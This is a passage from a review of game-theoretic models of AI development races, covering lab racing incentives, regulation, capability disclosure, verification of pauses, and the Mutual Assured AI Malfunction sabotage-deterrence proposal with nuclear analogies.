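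Gan separates two reasons for hurrying that the other models combine. Each lab wants a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and keep that share fixed throughout. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain.

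Another month of delay gives safety research more time, though it also means another month of exposure to the systems that already exist. What counts is how much the month lowers the cumulative hazard, meaning the hazard rate added up over the whole period. The smallest reduction that makes the month worthwhile is

- r under a common rule that sets one research share for every lab
- Nr + κ(N − 1)π for a racing lab

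N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The first term is Nr instead of r because a racing lab counts only one Nth of the danger it adds. The second term is the incentive to win the prize. In it, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With Gan's figures of N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the common rule requires a reduction of 0.0025, while a racing lab requires 0.0075 + 0.075 = 0.0825, 33 times as much.

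| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing is riskier than the common rule because labs compete for a prize for speed and because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The share of the gap in risk that the prize explains depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first had to count all the danger it creates, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards would account for only 39 percent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the danger gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. Averaged over both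 orders, the prize explains 65 percent of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, it explains 44 percent.

The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ to fit the racing labs' research share rather than measuring the pull of the prize, so that pull accounts for whatever the other terms do not. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much commercial rivalry matters in reality, but they show how a very fast race can occur even with a modest discount rate and a large shared danger.

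The model also suggests that restraint by one lab has limited value. If one of the three cut its research to 0.06 percent, the others would slow from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to weigh the full danger of its research. In practice, however, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they release.

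Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from getting ahead.

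The audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety research. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The drop would be larger if labs did not respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

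Gan's conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The labs fix their research shares at the start and cannot react to one another, so an auditor's findings could not change any lab's pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster news of a rival's progress can make pacing possible. Audits might help in the same way if rivals could see the results, but the accord does not require companies to publish them.

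### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that players calculate their best move. In its evolutionary model, developers from a population race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and some start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a disaster that destroys their winnings. The probability of disaster is pᵣ for developers who never take precautions.

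When the final prize is close and far larger than the income along the way, two thresholds matter:

- Developers as a group do better if all are safe when pᵣ is above 1 − 1/s.
- Safe behaviour tends to spread when pᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 in the upper threshold comes from the payoffs. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers become safe without regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if they were all safe, but they copy the unsafe winners, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues find that forcing developers to be safe would lower welfare.

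When more than two teams compete in each race, regulation is useful under a wider range of conditions, because a single unsafe team can beat all the others. If the prize is very distant, income from each round matters more, and the chance of catching unsafe developers becomes important. Safe behaviour then spreads more easily, sometimes more than is best for welfare in the model, so less monitoring can raise welfare.

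That standard is the average payoff of the developers. At a 30 percent risk of disaster, two unsafe developers expect 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what two safe ones would get, so by this standard a 5 percent gain is worth a 30 percent chance of disaster. This is reasonable if the disaster is a failed product. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the damage among the competitors and got the same thresholds for a short race, but their calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race. The 33 percent threshold therefore does not show when regulation is justified for a catastrophe that could kill many of those people.

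### Why the models disagree

Whether greater danger slows a race depends mostly on what a player gains by holding back. Tan's players gain nothing, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model gains a period of safety, and possibly a permanent agreement once the rival has caught up. A warning shot that convinced everyone the hazard was higher would therefore push Fudenberg and Koh's firms towards pacing but would not change how Tan's players behave. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better if one developer is well ahead, and Tan's fits better if several could deploy within weeks of each other.

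The models also differ in what firms can win. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, and a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business. In Tan's model the loser gets nothing, and Gan's labs compete for a prize worth half of what they have at stake. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races, and notes that labs could also cooperate on safety tests or agree to share extraordinary profits. The criticism is fair, and the choice of prize greatly affects the results. In Tan's example, splitting the prize equally ends the rush, and in Gan's model, labs with no reward for speed would take 55 months instead of 18.

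A voluntary pledge fails in Gan's model because nobody can punish a lab that breaks it, but such a pledge can hold in the RAND game if the other country would notice in time and race in return. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a future race cannot make firms pace if they would rather race from the start. A company leader's sincere call for pacing could therefore fail either because rivals could cheat unseen or because the firms think the danger is too small to justify the lost growth. Better monitoring would address only the first problem.

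## What rivals know about each other

Monitoring can also make a race more dangerous. A developer that finds a rival close behind may drop precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, for example, two hostile teams can become more dangerous when they learn how skilled they both are.

### Disclosing capabilities

In that model the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep its payoffs, including the enmity e, but add luck. As before, a state's performance k is its capability x, which lies between 0 and µ, minus its safety level s. The chance that state 1 wins is now

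1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here m measures how decisive the race is. A rival with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 88 percent at m = 20.

The effect of disclosure is easiest to see when m is so large that luck plays no part. A state that knows only its own capability then chooses s = x/(1 + e). If both states know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, the chances of disaster are:

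| Capabilities | Each state knows only its own | Each state knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.91 | 47% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.55 | 47% | 50% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 47% | 0% |

Disclosure makes the leader reckless against a close rival and careful against a distant one. The net effect depends partly on how much capabilities vary. If they range from 0 to 3, disclosure raises the average chance of disaster from 13 to 27 percent. If they range only from 0 to 1, it lowers the chance slightly, from 65 to 63 percent, because states that know they are weak take large risks anyway.

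The effect of disclosure also depends on luck. With e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure raises the risk when m is above 6 and lowers it when m is below 6. A lower m makes the race less decisive, so cutting corners gains little even against a close rival, and states that know they are close quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly because they expect a wider gap, where a little luck seldom changes who wins.

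States that do not know even their own capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own, because they cannot tell whether they need to cut corners. In all three cases, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions.

Races probably become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly how long the remaining work would take. On this reasoning, disclosure becomes more dangerous as the race nears its end.

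Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. But this is weak evidence for disclosure, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

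### Warnings that reveal progress

A laboratory can also reveal its progress by warning people about a danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching software. But advanced projects produce such evidence more often, so a rival may conclude from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most from this and warn less often.

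Paying laboratories to publish warnings also makes their rivals more likely to rush. If a subsidy doubles what a laboratory gains from a warning, then over a wide range the number of warnings doubles. The chance that each warning makes the rival speed up also doubles, so rushed responses quadruple. An official who counted only the warnings would miss this increase and think the subsidy was working well.

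Voluntary warnings lower the risk of an accident in Ding's model even without a subsidy. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it stays silent if a warning would provoke its rival and add more danger than the defenders could remove. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce how often a public warning provokes the rival.

Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI has reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

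### A laggard that can still deploy first

A wide gap is safe in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model if the laggard has little chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the laggard deploy an inferior version before the leader is ready. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, visible to both, and some chance of moving up in each period. It can deploy any version up to its own level, or wait. Deploying its most advanced version is risky until it reaches level 3, where the technology is safe and always works. Deploying a version one level lower is safer. Waiting therefore lowers the danger but gives the rival time to go first. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e below 1.

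Suppose the level-1 version ends the race in 14 percent of attempts. A state at level 2 understands this version well, so it has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 1 has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If that state would otherwise certainly lose, one attempt is worthwhile when

0.03e > 0.11(1 − e)

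which means e above about 0.79. The effect of the laggard catching up therefore depends on enmity, roughly as follows:

- Above 0.79, the laggard gambles. The danger falls if it catches up, because it can then use the same version at a 1 percent risk.
- Between 0.14 and 0.79, the laggard waits. The danger rises if it catches up, because tied states both deploy the level-1 version.
- Below 0.14, both states wait for the safe technology.

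A laggard whose technology rarely works will wait even if enmity is high. Openness about methods might therefore reduce risk by bringing a desperate laggard level with the leader, or increase it by making a hopeless laggard capable enough to gamble.

Sharing safety research can backfire too. In one example with e = 0.3, both states deploy their most advanced versions if the risk of doing so is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one is ahead. A discovery that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make both deploy immediately. A much larger improvement would still help. Stafford and colleagues find that smaller improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states are already taking the risk.

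### Verifying a pause

A country can learn who is ahead from spies who report how good its rival's best AI model is. To find out whether the rival is keeping a promise, inspectors can count its chips and check what they are running. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much inspection a promise to pause would need.

Two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if its rival does not find out in time. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. With P as the probability of timely detection, complying is at least as good as cheating if

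2.5 ≥ P × 1 + (1 − P) × 3.2

so P must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. Inspectors can miss two-thirds of violations and still deter them.

Inspectors have to catch cheating before it is too late to respond. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they discover it within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). With w = 12, m needs to be only 0.032, which is an average wait of 31 months. Halving the available time doubles the rate required for the same chance of discovery.

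That time shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power. A follower that began cheating after a year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, until they cost more than the countries gain from the pause. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference to when that happens:

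| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

These dates are only illustrations, because Gan had no evidence to base the payoffs on. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If only finishing first mattered, a cheating follower would gain nothing in the basic example, since the leader would still finish first after the pause.

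Deterring most cheating also takes much less inspection than reliably catching it. At the minimum rate of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that fears a reckless rival may find that risk unacceptable, but cutting it to 10 percent would take six times as much inspection, far more than either country would pay for.

The threat to restart must also be believable. In the AI scenario behind Gan's model, a race that began at the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of inspection would deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research.

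### Slow news and intrusive inspections

A delay in learning what a rival has done can prevent restraint, even if nobody makes a promise. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop developing, and that learn of the other's stop after a random delay. If they learn slowly enough, racing forever is an equilibrium and disaster is certain. If they learn quickly, both eventually stop, but each would prefer that the other stop first.

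When the firms have only moderate trust in each other, somewhat faster news can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each loses less by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped. That equilibrium returns when news is fast enough for a firm that stops to expect its rival to follow soon.

Inspections can also threaten the country that accepts them. Katzke and Futerman cite an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often reveals too much. A list of data centres, for example, would also help a rival that wanted to sabotage them. Katzke and Futerman think the problem is milder for AI, since a state could keep its military systems out of the data centres it opens to inspectors. Gan counts only the expense of running inspections, so any harm to security would make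 a pause harder to sustain than the table suggests.

### Technology in return for restraint

Some agreements may need less inspection. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also checks that those states are not building bombs. In the AI version, the leader regularly shares older discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, both race.

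When the stakes are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it is three behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Paying the laggard can fail where sharing technology works, because the laggard falls further behind while the payments continue, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. Sharing technology preserves the laggard's ability to return to the race.

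Stafford and Trager then let the laggard do research in secret. The deal can still hold, because secret research costs money and may cause an accident that exposes it, while the laggard receives the leader's older discoveries anyway. In another version the leader can hide its discoveries, so it promises to share one at fixed intervals. This deal can also hold, but it collapses if an unlucky leader runs out of discoveries to share. These results hold only for some values of the model's parameters, and in each version only one side can hide anything.

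A larger drawback is that only the laggard holds back, while the leader keeps working towards the most powerful AI and may cause accidents on the way. Many countries accepted a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, but a great power might refuse to leave the race permanently in exchange for its rival's older technology.

### When openness helps

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that learns its rival is close can change only its own precautions. It chooses once, so it cannot offer to hold back if its rival does, or punish a broken promise. In Gan's model, inspectors report their findings while a country can still respond, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. Stafford and Trager give much the same explanation for the disagreement over openness.

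| What a state learns | What it can do | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival is close, and there is no agreement | Cut corners | More dangerous if small leads are decisive |
| Its rival is far away, and there is no agreement | Relax, or gamble if it is behind | Safer unless a hostile laggard can deploy first |
| Its rival is cheating, and there is time to respond | Resume its own programme | Restraint can hold |
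| Its rival has cheated, and it is too late to respond | Very little | Restraint fails |

The same fact about a rival can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. News that a rival has trained a much stronger model would speed up an ordinary race, but during a pause it would expose cheating and make it unprofitable. Likewise, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer firms can hide what they have built.

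In practice, governments cannot keep the two kinds of information fully separate. To decide how often to inspect, they need to know how quickly a cheating country could catch up, which depends on both sides' capabilities. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the original follower. If negotiators exchange this information, discover that their countries are nearly level, and then fail to agree, the race could become more dangerous. A neutral inspectorate could reduce this danger by keeping the figures confidential and telling each side only how much inspection it recommends, though the countries might infer from a demanding schedule that the race was close.

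## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that cannot get its rival to accept an agreement can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project instead. The best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), takes its name and some of its reasoning from nuclear deterrence.

### Threats that leave something to chance

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Neither could credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because that would be suicidal. Schelling argued that a country can still threaten to do something that might get out of hand, such as stopping the other side's ships. Each step increases the danger to both sides. The crisis ends when one side backs down or events get out of control.

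Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gives a formal version of this contest, which strategists call brinkmanship. Suppose winning a crisis is worth W to a country, backing down costs it B and a nuclear war costs it N. If it could win by running a risk r of war, it would do so as long as W(1 − r) − Nr was at least −B. The largest risk it would accept is its resolve:

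R = (W + B)/(W + N)

With W = 10, B = 10 and N = 190, resolve is 20/200, or 10 percent.

If both sides know which of them has more resolve, there is no crisis, because the less resolute side would have to give way eventually and so gives way at once. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Powell compares them to an auction in which the bids are risks. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk at which the lower bidder quits. In one of his examples, each side sees an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, and a country whose resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of about 1.5 percent.

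*Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) presents a later version of the model in which the challenger chooses how much force to use, and more force brings more risk. The challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more resolute of the two.

### False alarms as a yearly risk

Powell's model explains why countries run risks in a crisis, but it does not estimate how large those risks are. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to do so for one route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in reply. They used a fault tree, as Barrett and Baum later did for superintelligence, and assumed that false alarms arrive at random at a constant average rate. If alarms of type i arrive xᵢ times a year and each leads to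 a launch with probability pᵢ, then

yearly probability of war = 1 − exp(−Σᵢ xᵢpᵢ)

Two serious alarms a year, each with a 0.5 percent chance of causing a launch, would give a yearly risk of about 1 percent.

The alarm rates came from American records for 1977 to 1983, when operators investigated between 43 and 255 possible attacks a year and quickly dismissed nearly all of them. The launch probabilities were much harder to estimate because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the alarms that had passed without a launch. After n such alarms, this method gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2). Halving the rate of alarms therefore does not halve the estimated risk, because fewer past alarms also means less evidence that people handle them safely.

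The mean estimate was 2 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. If the rate stayed constant for 50 years, the low end of that range would mean a 1 percent chance of war and the high end a 97 percent chance. The policy comparison was steadier. These are the median yearly risks:

| Policy | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
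| Both countries lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both keep missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Moving the submarines gives leaders more time to find out that an alarm is false. It does better than lowering the alert level under both sets of assumptions, even though the present risk is three times as high under one set as under the other.

Barrett and colleagues treat the chance of a crisis as a fixed input, averaging about 2.7 percent a year. If launches are possible only in a crisis, the mean risk of war is about 1 percent a year, so very roughly one crisis in three would end in war. A country with a resolve of 10 percent would have to back down long before such a crisis ended.

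### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before the project is finished, because the rival might otherwise gain weapons that nobody could resist, or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state that expects this should see little point in making the bid.

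Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation will arise by itself, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable. Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke an attack. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and would not fortify them heavily. Inspections would help them distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

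Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attacker, but retaliation comes too late to save the country that carries it out. Under MAIM, a state threatens to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished, which deters the rival by making the project likely to fail. That threat is easier to believe because the saboteur still has something to save. But it may also be too mild. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks later quoted in a reply to critics, point out that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try.

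### How likely sabotage has to be

A simple illustrative condition, which does not come from Hendrycks and colleagues, makes this objection more precise. Suppose a successful project gains a state G compared with holding back, and a project that a rival stops costs it L. The rival detects the project in time with probability d, and sabotage then stops it with probability s. The project's expected value is (1 − ds)G − dsL, so deterrence works if

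ds ≥ G/(G + L)

With G = 80 and L = 20, deterrence requires ds to be at least 0.8. If d = 0.9 and s = 0.7, ds is only 0.63, and the state expects to gain 17 by going ahead. Even perfect detection would raise ds only to 0.7, which is still too low. If Rehman and colleagues are right that L is close to zero, sabotage has to be almost certain to succeed.

The threatening state could also deter the project by adding punishment, which at ds = 0.63 would mean raising L from 20 to 47. A danger of losing control would make deterrence easier too. If a completed project had a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which its owner lost 200, G would fall to 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 200 = 24, and with L still at 20, a ds of 0.55 would be enough.

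The threatener must also be willing to act. Let q be the probability that a suspicious project really is dangerous, H the harm it would do if completed and E the expected cost of escalation. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

q × s × H > E

Suppose one in ten of a rival's large projects is a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of those, but they also flag 20 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, they flag 9 dangerous ones and 18 harmless ones, so q is one-third. With s = 0.7 and H = 100, sabotaging a flagged project prevents an expected harm of about 23. If E is 30, the state will not attack, and a rival that knows this will not be deterred. Cutting false alarms to 5 percent would raise q to two-thirds and the expected benefit to about 47, which exceeds E and makes the threat believable.

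### Detecting a bid for dominance

Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is mainly about d and q. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these may be poor guides to progress, partly because better algorithms are hard to detect by satellite. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Conversely, a country that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service may look as if it is racing to superintelligence.

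Arnold adds that many laboratories work at once, that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that spies can also steal a rival's methods. If missing a real bid would mean permanent domination, a government may attack on weak evidence. In the example above, raising H from 100 to 1,000 makes sabotage worthwhile even though two in three targets are harmless. Each side may then strike early because it expects the other to do so.

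Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the race would be calm without MAIM, but it does not show that announcing a policy of sabotage makes mistaken attacks less likely. To reduce that risk, they rely on transparency measures, which they hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept.

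The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that using the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency is circular, because states need transparency to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to identify, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI, but that would look more like blackmail than self-defence.

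MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line. The threatening state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly, and it must have the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

MIRI sees the most problems with the choice of red line. Hendrycks has suggested forbidding an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without human help. But companies could automate a little more of their research each month, without any single step seeming to justify an attack. Once the fleet was running, there might be little time to stop it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Those are easier to monitor, but the earlier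 line would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect recursive AI self-improvement to take months or years, which would leave enough time for sabotage. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. For example, American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

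Powell's model suggests a limit to this argument. Vagueness about the line does little harm if everyone knows that the defender cares more than the attacker about what the line protects, such as the defender's own power grid. With superintelligence, neither side knows how much the other would risk to get it or to prevent it, and that kind of uncertainty produces crises.

### Stopping the project without starting a war

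Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI notes that engineers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams have often slowed each other's projects through sabotage without stopping them. Delay matters a good deal in the condition above because a delayed state may be able to try again. If ds is 0.63 for each attempt, the state's chance of succeeding at least once is 37 percent after one attempt, 60 percent after two and 75 percent after three.

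Wildeford and Delaney think in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the greater difficulty is that the target can deter the saboteur. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might risk nuclear war, since the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. In the example with few false alarms, the expected benefit of sabotage was 47, so a threat that raised the loss due to escalation from 30 to 50 would be enough to deter it.

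Wildeford and Delaney also question how much is at stake. China may stay only months behind, steal the leading model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate whatever AI the United States has. In that case G and H are both smaller than MAIM assumes, and a state would have less reason either to bid for dominance or to attack a rival's bid. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

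Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution and forces that survive a first strike, and find MAIM weak or uncertain on all of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a preventive attack needs neither of those two, since sabotage ruins a training run whoever carries it out. They are right about attacks meant only to stop a project, but they also want states to use small attacks to express growing alarm, which an anonymous attack does poorly. If the saboteur identifies itself, it invites the retaliation that Wildeford and Delaney describe.

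Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue its project. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would leave less for research and reveal its intentions. This is plausible, but the same protection would make later sabotage less likely to succeed and might force an attacker to use missiles instead of cyberattacks.

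The conditions for a stable standoff may be narrow. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security must be strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. They rate the danger of losing control as medium under threatened sabotage and high in a race led by the American government, and the danger of war as high in both. These ratings are judgments rather than calculations, and Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which prefers an international halt.

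### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage alone will be enough to deter rivals. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China actually carry out sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes competition worse. Only accumulating shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, can make cooperation on nonproliferation possible.

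Some invented payoffs show how this sequence can work:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| United States sabotages | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

Sabotage is the dominant strategy because it raises a country's payoff by 2 whatever the other does. But if sabotage by either country prolongs the rivalry and creates a danger that lowers each country's expected payoff by h, sabotaging a cooperative rival yields 12 − h. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium once h exceeds 2. If h grows by 1 with every round of rivalry, and the countries consider only the current round, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium in the third round.

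A wonder weapon makes cooperation harder to reach. If sabotaging a cooperative rival also gave a country time to build such a weapon, raising its payoff from 12 to 20, cooperation would be an equilibrium only if the shared danger, h, exceeded 10. At h = 12, a country would cooperate if it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the rival could also use the weapon to disarm a country that had cooperated, cutting that country's payoff from 4 to −10 before subtracting the shared danger, the required confidence would rise to 89 percent. Cooperation would still be an equilibrium, but two suspicious governments would probably not reach it.

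Root's result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition makes restraint easier to sustain in Abraham and colleagues' RAND game, where a country that cheats faces a permanent race afterwards. A wonder weapon could remove that penalty by leaving the other country unable to respond. Future rounds would then mostly add to the value of striking first.

### Riding out a rival's success

Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, starts from the belief behind these games that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They warn that this belief could drive an all-out race. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and hope that a more resilient AI industry and stronger defences would keep America's long-term options open.

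The rideout strategy takes nearly the opposite approach to MAIM on protecting AI projects. A resilient industry is harder to sabotage, which lowers s, and MAIM depends on s staying high. The rideout strategy would have to make up for this by reducing G, what a rival gains from getting ahead. With L = 20 and ds = 0.63, a rival no longer wants to bid for dominance once G falls from 80 to 34. If both countries protected their projects so well that ds fell to 0.27, G would have to fall to about 7.

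The main disagreement is over whether any defence could reduce the gain that much. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than others could field defences. If Wildeford and Delaney are right that nuclear forces would remain a credible deterrent, surviving a rival's success looks much more feasible. Resilience also offers less protection against a rival that loses control of its AI than against one that uses it for conquest. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay from a RAND project, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the two countries, which could address loss of control more directly.

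Powell's work on missile defence gives a further reason to look closely at what a defence protects. Powell found that unless missile defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of a nuclear strike on the United States, because the country would press harder in a crisis. Such defences lower N, the cost of war, and halving N in the brinkmanship example raises resolve from 10 to 19 percent. Defences that let a country live with a rival's AI lead instead lower B, the cost of backing down, which makes the country less willing to risk a war to stop its rival's project. If B fell from 10 to 2 and N stayed the same, resolve would fall to 6 percent.

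## Tests of the models against behaviour

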